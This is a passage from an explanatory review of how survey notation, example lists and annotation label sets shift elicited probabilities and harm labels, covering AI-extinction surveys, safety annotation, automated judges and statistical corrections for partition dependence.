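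Research on other risks suggests that notation alone could lower the answers, but by far less. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that writing a probability as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage raised people's perception of the risk by 30 percentage points. If 1 in 100 feels more dangerous than 1%, someone with a fixed level of worry would choose a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X". However, the experiment tested no probabilities below 0.1%, and the difference may shrink for smaller risks. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that people's average estimates were in some cases lower when they gave a number of slopes or days out of 100 instead of a percentage chance. Neither study asked people to fill in X for an event as rare as a lightning death.

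The examples also seem to influence people's answers. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes a later variant that left out the least likely examples. Several respondents simply gave the lowest probability still on the list. Karger says these people may be poor at judging small probabilities, or may only want to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, people who answered "1 in 10 million" would mean "less likely than anything else here", and whoever chose the examples would have determined the number.

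Examples can also make an answer more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Both guesses used the "1 in X" format, so the notation cannot explain the change, though one person's guess is weak evidence.

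### The same event on a different scale

Both forms asked about extinction by 2100 against the single alternative that it does not happen, so this effect is not partition dependence in the strict sense. The equal share was 50% on both forms, so the linear mixture predicts the same answer for each. The entropy model can reproduce the two medians if λ is about 0.18 on the percentage form and 1 on the other, but it does not explain why λ would change with the notation.

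The survey changed the response scale. Most people answer in whole percentages, and there are none between 0% and 1%. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 must think to write 0.01%, or else choose between 0%, which suggests extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that for chances below 1%, frequencies may be more useful than percentages because they avoid such decimals.

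The "1 in X" scale has a similar gap at the high end. If X is a whole number, the highest possible answers are 100%, 50% and 33%, so a respondent who considers extinction 70% likely cannot say so. Larger values of X also mean smaller risks, which confuses people. According to the same paper, readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Some respondents could make the same mistake and enter a large number to express a large risk.

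But a shortage of small whole numbers cannot be the full explanation. On the original percentage form, the public's median for extinction caused by AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. So at least half of the respondents wrote a decimal or a zero for 2030. The median for 2050 was a thousand times higher, which suggests that once people thought the risk was more than "practically zero", they went straight to 1%.

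People may also use a scale to work out what a normal answer is. In an experiment published in 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from six options, from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's six options ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that respondents took the middle of the scale to represent the average viewer and placed themselves in relation to it.

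By analogy, a respondent who sees a list that runs from a coin toss to a newborn's chance of becoming president may infer that one-in-a-million answers are normal, while a percentage box suggests numbers from 0 to 100. The influence could well be stronger for extinction than for television, because viewers can remember what they watched. But the institute's respondents filled in their own X instead of picking a range, so the television result is only indirect evidence.

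### Fourteen options below 10%

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raised a similar objection to a multiple-choice survey that asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Respondents chose the closest of 33 options. Fourteen were below 10%, beginning with 0.0001%, and only two were above 90% (95% and 100%).

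Bensinger argued that so many fine distinctions between low probabilities made low answers seem more normal and expected. The lowest options also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll down three screens to see any as high as 65%, but thought the order probably mattered less. The layout favours low answers from anyone without a firm view. Someone who picked an option at random would answer below 10% in 42% of cases and above 90% in 6%, while someone who picked the middle of the list would answer 20%.

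Still, the five options below 1% had a purpose, because without them the list, like whole percentages, would have offered nothing between 0% and 1%. The designers could have added matching options at the top, up to 99.9999%, but many extreme values at both ends might lead respondents to think that extreme confidence is normal. The list also favoured high answers in one way, since it included 100% but not 0%.

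Bensinger had run a separate survey of people working on long-term AI risk, which asked for a probability without offering options. The 44 respondents gave a median probability of 30% that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The multiple-choice survey asked about a different event, so comparing the answers cannot show how much the options mattered. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger acknowledged that respondents might have been influenced by knowing that the survey's author considered AI very risky. Another commenter thought that the small effects of noise, a tendency for publicly attributed estimates to be lower, and Bensinger's known views might together explain why these respondents gave higher estimates than earlier groups. Nobody randomly assigned respondents to the two formats, so Bensinger's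 criticism is plausible but untested.

### Which answer to trust

The "1 in X" format is better for writing down small probabilities. But that doesn't make the 1 in 15 million figure a better measure of public belief than 5%, because respondents may have taken that figure from the examples.

Two other questions in the public survey help to check this. Williams reports that the median respondent expected humans to go extinct in 2500. If the risk is the same every year and reaches 50% by 2500, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. That is roughly double the percentage answer and more than a million times the "1 in X" answer. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 1 in 15 million by 2100, humanity would have an even chance of surviving another 800 million years.

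This supports the percentage answer only modestly. A commenter on Williams's post suggested that people had imagined an extinction scenario and given its date, without weighing the chance that it would never happen. The respondents' median prediction for future births was also only 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in the 2090s, four centuries before the predicted extinction. The medians come from separate questions, so they need not describe any one person. Even so, they suggest that many respondents had no settled number in mind. If so, neither format could recover an underlying belief, because there was none.

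Karger gives an example of how loosely people use these numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's account, she claimed to be an optimist and then said "maybe like 15%". Words may be more informative for people who use numbers this way. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination suggesting that a verbal question may predict behaviour better than one asking for a percentage. The drawback is that two people may describe the same probability differently, one as "small" and the other as "moderate".

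Other surveys have also found a figure of 5%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports the same US median for extinction this century. But similar results from similar questions do not show that the number is right, and estimates for AI vary more. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier US survey with a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Neither of the institute's public figures is much of a guide to the actual risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the educated public was substantially less accurate than both the superforecasters and the experts on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

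It is unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, their medians for AI would both be near 1 in 300,000. The tournament's background material on AI risk may also have anchored its percentage estimates, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

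### Separating the format from the examples

A split-ballot test could fill in the missing combinations by randomly assigning people to one of four forms: percentages or "1 in X", each with or without the ten examples. The examples would match the form's notation, so lightning would be listed as 0.0003% on the percentage form and 1 in 300,000 on the "1 in X" form. Both "1 in X" groups would give low answers if the notation caused the drop, while both groups shown the examples would give low answers if the examples caused it.

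In the discussion of the tournament, a commenter proposed adding a "1 in X" form whose examples were all fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If people gave much higher answers on this form than on the one with the original examples, the choice of examples would have to be the reason.

People can write 0% but no value of X gives zero, so the analysis could compare the share of answers below a fixed point, such as 1 in 10,000. The test should also include rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Checking those answers against records would show whether the examples improve people's judgment or merely lower their estimates. Accuracy on bee stings might not carry over to extinction, which has no such records.

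No published study of AI risk appears to have used this design. Kestin and Soares used the same format before and after their event. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities, as AI Impacts had done, but everyone given fixed dates answered with a percentage from 0 to 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest. It listed finding better ways to elicit low probabilities as a research aim in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, and by September 2024 it was running a large experiment on this, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some methods were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that the institute had answers from only a few hundred people and the pattern might not hold. It had not yet tried the examples on superforecasters or experts.

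## Harm labels given by annotators

Extinction surveys collect probabilities, but most human judgments in AI evaluation are labels. An annotator might read a chatbot's reply to a question about picking locks and mark it as safe or unsafe. Developers usually collect several labels for each reply, keep the most common one, and report the share of unsafe replies as a safety score. When testers try to make a model misbehave, the share of attempts that succeed is called the attack success rate.

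Developers also use human labels to choose automated judges, which are language models that label the outputs of other AI systems far more cheaply than people can. They usually have several candidate models label a sample of items that people have already labelled, then pick the one whose labels match the human labels most often. If the label set distorted the human labels, the distortion can spread to everything the judge labels afterwards.

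### How label sets differ

The simplest label set has two options, "safe" and "unsafe". Other sets list kinds of harm or grade severity, and only some let annotators say they are unsure. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses five grades for social media posts, from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful", with "ambiguous" in the middle. Annotators also select a target category for each post and explain their label in at least 50 words.

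Harm taxonomies can differ widely in their label sets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) classifies tweets by the definitions in Twitter's hateful conduct policy. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studies AI-generated images made from prompts written to provoke harmful content.

| | Tweets | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Hate, offensive or neutral (exactly one) | How harmful, on a five-point scale, to the annotator and to others |
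| Kinds of harm | Hate is then divided into violent and non-violent, and some tweets get extra labels for other sensitive content | Biased, sexually explicit or violent |
| Option to be unsure | Not among the three categories | Yes |
| Origin of the categories | The platform's rules | The dataset of prompts |

An image of a street fight would count as violent under the image taxonomy whatever the motive for the fight, but a tweet enters the "violent" category only if annotators have first marked it as hate. The two datasets' shares of violent content are therefore not comparable, even if every annotator applied the definitions perfectly.

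### A simple guessing model

Suppose an annotator cannot decide how to label an item and picks an option at random. If the options are "safe" and "harmful", the chance that the item is labeled harmful is 1/2. If the form replaces "harmful" with five kinds of harm, five of the six options count as harmful, and the chance rises to 5/6.

The table applies this model to 100 items, of which 20 are ambiguous. Everyone agrees that 10 of the other 80 are harmful.

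| Options on the form | Ambiguous items labelled harmful | Harmful items in total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, harmful | 10.0 | 20.0% |
| Safe, harmful, unsure | 6.7 | 16.7% |
| Safe, five kinds of harm | 16.7 | 26.7% |
| Safe, five kinds of harm, unsure | 14.3 | 24.3% |
| Five kinds of safe content, harmful | 3.3 | 13.3% |

Replacing one harm option with five raises the total for the same items by a third, from 20% to 26.7%. It could also change which of two AI systems looks safer. Suppose a rival system produces 17 clearly harmful replies and only 8 ambiguous ones. The rival scores 21% with two options, so it looks less safe than the system in the table. With five kinds of harm, it scores 23.7% and looks safer.

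The share of items counted as harmful also depends on how the developer combines labels. Suppose three annotators guess independently on the form with five kinds of harm. If the developer first converts every label to "safe" or "harmful" and then takes the majority, 93% of the ambiguous items count as harmful, which brings the share among all items to 28.5%. If the developer instead requires two annotators to pick the same label, 56% of the ambiguous items have no majority. If the developer drops those, 19.6% of the remaining items count as harmful, almost the same as with two options.

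This model applies a theory about probabilities to labels, so it needs its own evidence. The menu experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues involved single choices, but the choices were not harm labels.

Annotators may handle doubt in other ways. Some may first guess between safe and harmful and only then choose the kind of harm, which gives harmful a probability of 1/2 on either form. Others may mark everything doubtful as safe, so the number of harm categories makes no difference. An annotator may also be sure that an item is harmful but unsure whether to call it harassment or hate, and guessing between those two does not change the total number of harmful labels.

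### Experiments on annotation screens

The closest experimental evidence concerns the layout of the labelling task. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, and a tweet could be hateful, offensive, both or neither. The same 3,000 tweets each received three labels in every version.

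| Version | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One screen with "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

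The single screen produced the lowest share of both labels. The guessing model predicts this, since someone who ticks one of three boxes at random marks a tweet as hate speech a third of the time, compared with half the time on a yes/no screen.

Guessing explains the sizes of the gaps less well. Annotators would have to guess in about 42% of cases to produce the gap of seven percentage points for offensive language. For hate speech, the gap between the single screen and the versions with two screens per tweet was only 1.4 to 2.8 points, which implies guessing in 8% to 17% of cases. Yet hate speech seems to have been harder to judge, because the most common labels from different versions matched less often. If guessing were the cause, hate speech should have had the larger gap.

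Kern and colleagues suggest other explanations. On the single screen, annotators were supposed to tick every label that applied, but some may have stopped after ticking one. Seeing the two labels side by side may also have led people to overemphasise the difference between them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Kern and colleagues found that answers can change even when the options stay the same. The four versions with separate questions all offered a yes/no choice about hate speech, so the equal share was always 1/2, but the share of tweets marked as hateful ranged from 28.2% to 33.5%. Annotators who labelled all their tweets twice gave fewer positive labels for whichever question came second. The researchers suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

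An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, also fits the guessing model poorly. Annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, when the questions were on separate screens. The 2023 result for the same label went in the opposite direction.

The layout also affected AI models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each version's labels and tested them all on tweets labelled under all five versions. For offensive language, classifiers trained on the single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Four fifths of the test labels came from versions with separate questions, which favoured classifiers trained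 on such labels, so the lower score does not prove that the single-screen labels were worse.

By 2026, language models were doing much of this labeling. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* tested seven of them on the same 3,000 tweets, using 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model's labels were highly consistent when it repeated the same task, but the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design.

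Human results were a poor guide to how the models would respond. Asking about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that the models marked by 2.7 points. A developer who tests a form on people therefore also has to test it on the automated judge. The designs did not vary the number of harm categories, so these results do not test the guessing model either.

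*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine language models on five datasets, using different definitions of toxicity. The models marked more items as toxic under broad definitions than under narrow ones. Adding a list of harms to a judge's instructions could similarly change what the judge takes "harmful" to mean.

### Forced choice and the selection of judges

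Some items have more than one reasonable label, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. For example, a joke about a colleague's accent could be affectionate or demeaning, so an annotator may consider both "safe" and "harmful" defensible. Under forced choice, the annotator must pick one label, and the dataset does not record that the other was also acceptable.

Suppose 100 people label the joke, and 60 choose "safe" and 40 choose "harmful", so the majority label is "safe". Now suppose the instructions let people mark every label they consider reasonable, and 30% of those who chose "safe" would also have marked "harmful". Then 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58 people consider "harmful" reasonable, and a filter that blocks anything above 50% would block the joke. Many rates other than 30% are consistent with the same 60 to 40 split, so we can't determine the true rate from forced-choice data alone.

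Experiments on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity, measured how this affects the choice of an automated judge. The researchers gave several commercial language models both kinds of instruction, ten times per item, and found that the models resolved doubt very differently. On a task about whether a text was fluent, a model that had picked the negative label had a chance of about 10% to 53% of also accepting the positive one, depending on the model.

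The researchers had only forced-choice labels from the human annotators, so they simulated the missing second labels, using rates within the range they had found among the models. They then estimated how well each judge would do in practice, for example at blocking the outputs that people would block. Picking the judge that best matched the forced-choice labels, as is usual, resulted in judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by comparing all the labels people considered reasonable.

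In a case study on toxicity, the best judge depended on how many of the people who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best if none would have, and Mistral Small was best if at least 30% would have. Sonnet agreed more with the forced-choice labels in both situations, although at the 30% rate its decisions matched people's 34.5% less often than Mistral Small's did. The estimated amount of toxic content was even more sensitive to this rate. With a cut-off of 50%, the estimate doubled when the rate rose from zero to 5%, presumably because many items were close to the cut-off.

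These models are now several generations old, so their rankings are of little use. A more important limitation is that the human answers were simulated. The simulation shows how badly forced choice could mislead a developer under plausible assumptions, but measuring how often this happens would require asking people for all the labels they consider reasonable. The researchers found that asking for all reasonable labels on only 100 items, and using forced-choice labels for the rest, would recover most of the benefit.

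The experiments also used the same list of options under both instructions, so they tested forced choice, not partition dependence. The two could still interact. An annotator torn between "safe" and "harassment" can tick both instead of guessing, which removes the reason for the jump from 1/2 to 5/6. But a longer list of harms gives annotators more boxes to tick, which could raise the total again if a developer counts an item as harmful whenever anyone ticks any harm.

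### Reasons outside the categories

A list of harms can also leave out what annotators are worried about. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, had 637 annotators each look at about 50 of 1,000 images, rate how harmful each one was and choose the kind of harm. Annotators could also explain their answers in their own words. They left 5,372 comments, and many of the reasons they gave did not fit the categories "biased", "sexually explicit" or "violent".

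Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had rated as not harmful. Distorted faces disturbed some annotators, though developers would normally treat them as a problem of image quality. Others also judged the prompt, although the instructions had told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

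The comments also suggest that annotators prioritized some harms over others. When an image contained nudity, some concentrated on that and paid less attention to stereotypes or violence. A form that allows only one kind of harm per image would then make stereotypes look rarer than they are. Wang and colleagues propose asking for a primary and a secondary label.

Every annotator saw the same categories, so none of this shows that the categories changed the harm ratings. The comments are also not a representative sample of opinion. They were optional, and a third of the annotators wrote none. The 14% who wrote more than 20 each (90 people) must have produced at least a third of all the comments.

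The ratings depended on whether annotators were asked about harm to themselves or to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, white annotators gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while black annotators gave 1.09 and 1.23. The gap between the two groups was therefore 0.39 for harm to themselves but only 0.19 for harm to others, so a form that asked only about others would have missed about half of it. The averages exclude "unsure" answers, so the score for an image that confused most annotators could come from the few who felt able to judge it.

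### Asking about violations first

Evaluators can collect detailed labels without putting them all in one list by branching, which means asking a broad question first and the details afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this order in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, including a meal planner and an assistant that discusses television without giving away the plot.

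Amironesei, in *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, explains that annotators begin each conversation with a risk assessment, in which they judge whether the application violated a guardrail. NIST (2025) uses "guardrail" for a requirement about what information an application may give. Annotators also assess four other aspects of the conversation:

- the content that the application produced
- the dynamics of the dialogue, such as whether the application met the user's requirements and how the conversation ended
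- the style of the interaction
- how useful the answers were

Under the guessing model, an undecided annotator reports a violation half the time, no matter how many kinds of content NIST asks about later. This makes results easier to compare when the detailed categories change, but half can still be the wrong rate. If only one in ten doubtful conversations breaks a rule, an annotator who guesses will report far too many violations.

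The protection also depends on annotators not thinking about the details when they answer the broad question. After 50 conversations, they know which questions follow each answer. If "violated" leads to more questions than "not violated", some may learn to answer "not violated" to finish sooner. Kern and colleagues cite several survey experiments in which people gave false answers to shorten an interview. Designers could avoid this incentive by asking the same number of questions after either answer, or by leaving the details to a later stage, as the tweet taxonomy does when it divides hate into violent and non-violent. ARIA's pilot did not compare branching with a single list, so the effect of branching on the number of reported violations is unknown.

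### The case for fixed labels

A fixed label set is useful when the question is whether content broke a particular rule. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* concerns how Twitter enforced its policy, and 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country, applied that policy's definitions. If each team had used its own idea of hate speech, a difference between countries could have come from the definitions instead of the enforcement. Fixed labels are also useful for legal categories, because a court or regulator deciding whether a threat was unlawful gets little help from knowing that an annotator found it "creepy".

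Fixed labels also take less work than written explanations. Three annotators labelled every tweet, so each additional question for the subset of 300,000 tweets meant 900,000 more answers. If the annotators had written a 50-word explanation for each answer, someone would have had to read and classify 45 million words.

Critics object that a single label per item makes people seem to agree more than they do. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and argues that developers too often treat disagreement as error. It describes a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did, so a majority vote among the students would have missed posts that community members considered aggressive. It also reports that annotators on some platforms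 risk losing pay if their answers depart from the instructions, which gives them a reason to hide their own view.

Annotators often disagree even when they have only three labels to choose from. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts used for training. In a separate test set of 1,924 posts, they disagreed on 950, and for 405 of those the only disagreement was between "hate speech" and "offensive".

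The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the categories. If an analyst merged "hate speech" and "offensive" into "harmful", the number of disputed posts in the test set would fall from 950 to 545, or from 49% to 28%. Merging the labels would cause this drop by itself, so it isn't evidence of partition dependence. Some annotators might have answered differently if the form had offered only "harmful" and "normal".

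*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* interprets these disputes as real differences about how severe a post must be to count as hate speech. That is plausible, but undecided annotators who guessed would also disagree most often near the boundary between two labels. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help separate the two explanations, since people with firm views should repeat their answers and people who guessed would often change theirs. Preserving every annotator's label protects minority opinions only if the labels reflect annotators' views rather than guesses.

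Disagreement also does not always reflect fixed differences between groups. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about whether a statement was an argument when they predicted other people's judgments than when they gave their own.

A developer can keep fixed labels and still report disagreement, for example by publishing how many annotators chose each label. The counts preserve differences between annotators, but they omit any second label that an annotator considered reasonable and any harm that was missing from the list.

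### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have randomly varied the number of harm categories while keeping everything else the same. Kern and colleagues came close, but they varied the order and layout of the questions and always asked about the same two harms. The claim that annotators label more items as harmful when given five harm options instead of one is therefore still a prediction from research on probability judgments and choices from menus.

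This would be fairly easy to test. All annotators would read the same definitions of five kinds of harm, with examples, and of five kinds of safe reply, such as a refusal or a news summary. They would then label the same chatbot replies. One group would choose between "safe" and "harmful", a second between "safe" and the five kinds of harm, and a third between "harmful" and the five kinds of safe reply. If a fifth of the replies were ambiguous and annotators guessed evenly among their available labels for those replies, the guessing model predicts that the second group would give 6.7 percentage points more harmful labels than the first, and the third group 6.7 points fewer.

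A fourth group could answer "safe or harmful?" before seeing the five kinds of harm. If its total of harmful labels matched the two-option group's, asking in two steps would have removed the effect of the longer list.

The experiment would not need to be unusually large. With about 180 annotators and 9,000 labels per version, Kern and colleagues detected a difference of 1.4 percentage points in the share of hate speech. A study of that size could probably detect the predicted effect even if annotators guessed on only a quarter of the ambiguous replies, which would shrink the gap to 1.7 points. The experiment should also include replies that experts consider clearly safe or clearly harmful. If the longer list changed the labels on those as well, guessing could not fully explain the effect.

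## Design practices that reduce the effect

Most remedies for partition dependence come from decision analysis, where an analyst may spend hours with one expert. AI surveys and labelling tasks usually allow a few minutes per question and have no interviewer, so some remedies transfer better than others. There is almost no evidence on how well these remedies work for questions about AI.

Forecasters might have to predict what the best AI system will score, out of 100, on a new software test at the end of 2027. One form offers three ranges: "below 40", "40 to 80" and "above 80". Another offers five by halving each of the two lower ranges. If the forecasters privately give a score above 80 a 10% chance, and the linear mixture holds with a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, they will report 17% on the three-range form and 13% on the five-range form.

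### Giving one person both forms

A researcher can give each forecaster both forms of a question, with unrelated questions in between, and then show them their two answers, such as 17% and then 13%. The forecaster keeps one of the two or picks a new number, and explains why.

In a chapter of *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Kugler, Smith and colleagues, 2008), Robert Clemen gives a reason for using several partitions. He and Fox divide a probability judgment into three stages, in which people interpret the categories, weigh the evidence for each and turn the result into a number. Careful definitions help with the first stage, and asking experts to explain their reasoning helps with the second. But Fox and Clemen think the bias towards equal probabilities enters at the third, where conscious reflection may do little to correct it. Asking for the same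 judgment with a different partition at least produces a contradiction that the expert can see.

It is less clear that people resolve the contradiction well. The same chapter describes research by Ordóñez and colleagues on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher value on the other. Having people choose and value the gambles side by side reduced the reversals only slightly, though paying them to be consistent helped more. In the financial aid experiment by Xing and colleagues, people who saw both sets of income ranges still followed the set they had to use.

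Reconciled answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who splits the difference between 17% and 13% will settle on 15%, which is further from the latent belief of 10% than the original 13%. To avoid this, one form's equal share should be above the likely belief and the other's below it. If the second form had 20 ranges, 19 of them below 80, the equal share would be 5% and the forecaster would report 8.5%, so the two answers would at least fall on either side of 10%. This is impractical for very rare events. For a catastrophe that someone gives a 0.1% chance, the second form would need more than 1,000 categories.

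The procedure roughly doubles the length of the questionnaire, and more intensive versions take much longer. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a programme that trains people to think deliberately about their preferences and has them practise on a familiar decision before the real one. Two oyster habitat managers who tried it gave answers that seemed free of the prominence effect, which is a different bias from partition dependence. With only two participants, this is only an indication that such training might help.

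### Giving different people different forms

Researchers can randomly assign each person one form so that no one copies or adjusts an earlier answer. They should give everyone the same definitions and publish the answer from each form as well as any average.

The main drawback of giving each forecaster only one form is a smaller sample per form. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study with 100 forecasters per form would miss a true four-point gap about half the time. With a panel of only 30 specialists, it is therefore better to have each person answer both forms.

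Readers may also mistake the spread for a margin of error. The forms gave 13% and 17%, both above the latent belief of 10%, because the equal share in each form was above 10%. A narrow spread could mean only that the forms were very similar.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) found in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that when people weight different objectives, group averages tend towards even weights and do not describe individual behaviour. If half of a panel splits 100 points 90 to 10 between two risks and the other half 10 to 90, the average is 50 each, though nobody leaned towards equal shares. An average close to the equal share is therefore weak evidence of partition dependence. A difference between randomly assigned forms is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many people the form influenced.

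### Estimating the latent belief from two forms

Suppose 800 forecasters answer the question about the software test, 400 on each form, and the averages are exactly as the linear mixture predicts. The analyst sees only these results:

| Score | Three-range form | Five-range form |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 31% | 33% (two ranges) |
| 40 to 80 | 52% | 54% (two ranges) |
| Above 80 | 17% | 13% |

"Above 80" is a single category on both forms, with an equal share of 1/3 on one and 1/5 on the other. If the latent belief and the weight w are the same on both, the two answers differ only because the equal shares differ:

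w = (0.17 − 0.13) / (1/3 − 1/5) = 0.04 / 0.133 = 0.30

The analyst then removes the equal share's contribution from either answer. On the three-range form:

p = (0.17 − 0.30 × 1/3) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%

The five-range form gives the same result, since (0.13 − 0.06) / 0.70 is also 10%.

The estimate of w is imprecise. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the four-point gap has a margin of error of about two points either way, so w could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.46. If the average of the two forms stays at 15%, the latent belief could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. Forms with more widely separated equal shares would make the estimate more precise. For example, a yes/no question and a ten-range form have equal shares of 50% and 10%, so the same w would produce a 12-point gap. However, the more the forms differ, the less reason there is to expect w to be the same on both.

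If w differs between the forms, the two answers for "above 80" are consistent with many different beliefs. Every row of this table reproduces the 17% and the 13%:

| w on the three-range form | w on the five-range form | Latent belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 13% |
| 0.26 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.51 | 0.65 | 0% |

A survey of this size couldn't determine which row is right from the answers for the other ranges. The two weights affect those answers too, but the weights that imply a belief of 6% would change them by only about one percentage point, which is too little to detect.

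The weights could realistically differ, since the pull towards equal shares varied from form to form in the coin-flip experiment. Suleymanov reduces this problem by estimating latent beliefs from yes/no questions alone, assuming the pull is equally strong in all of them. This requires enough yes/no questions about the same quantity.

The result also depends on the formula. For the same data, the entropy model gives a latent belief of about 8% if forecasters considered the two halves of each split range equally likely. A survey report should therefore give the 17% and the 13% first, and present the 10% as one model's estimate if w is constant.

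### Subtracting one answer from another

Clemen and Ulu propose a correction that does not require estimating w first. It relies on a pattern known as interior additivity, which George Wu and Richard Gonzalez had observed earlier. Instead of asking for the probability of A directly, the analyst asks for the probability of "A or B" and the probability of B, then subtracts:

indirect P(A) = P(A or B) − P(B)

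Suppose forecasters answer separate yes/no questions, each with an equal share of 1/2. If their latent beliefs in A and B are a and b, the linear mixture gives:

[(1 − w)(a + b) + w/2] − [(1 − w)b + w/2] = (1 − w)a

The equal shares cancel, but the indirect probabilities are all still too small by the same factor. Dividing each by their total corrects this.

For the software test, suppose forecasters' latent beliefs are 30% for "below 40", 60% for "40 to 80" and 10% for "above 80", and w is 0.3. If asked three yes/no questions, they would say 64% for "above 40", 57% for "40 to 80" and 22% for "above 80". The indirect probabilities are then 64 − 57 = 7% for "above 80" and 64 − 22 = 42% for "40 to 80". For "below 40", the indirect probability is the 78% left for scores of 80 or less minus the 57% for "40 to 80", or 21%.

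| Score | Direct yes/no answer | Indirect probability | After dividing by the total of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 36% | 21% | 30% |
| 40 to 80 | 57% | 42% | 60% |
| Above 80 | 22% | 7% | 10% |

The last column matches the latent beliefs. The method works only if some outcomes fall outside both A and B. People give an event that is sure to happen 100%, with no pull towards 50%, so if A and B covered every possible score, the subtraction would give 100 − 78 = 22%, the same biased figure as the direct answer.

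In one of Wu and Gonzalez's experiments, the indirect probability of an event was about the same whichever second event they used, but it differed substantially from the direct answer. Both results fit the linear mixture. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents the evidence that the correction reduces partition dependence as preliminary, and Clemen's chapter leaves the question of whether the correction improves on standard practice to later studies.

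Rounding is a serious problem because subtraction can magnify small errors. If forecasters round 64% to 65%, 57% to 55% and 22% to 20%, the corrected chance of a score above 80 is 12.5%. If they instead round 57% to 60%, the corrected chance is 7%. The method can even produce negative probabilities.

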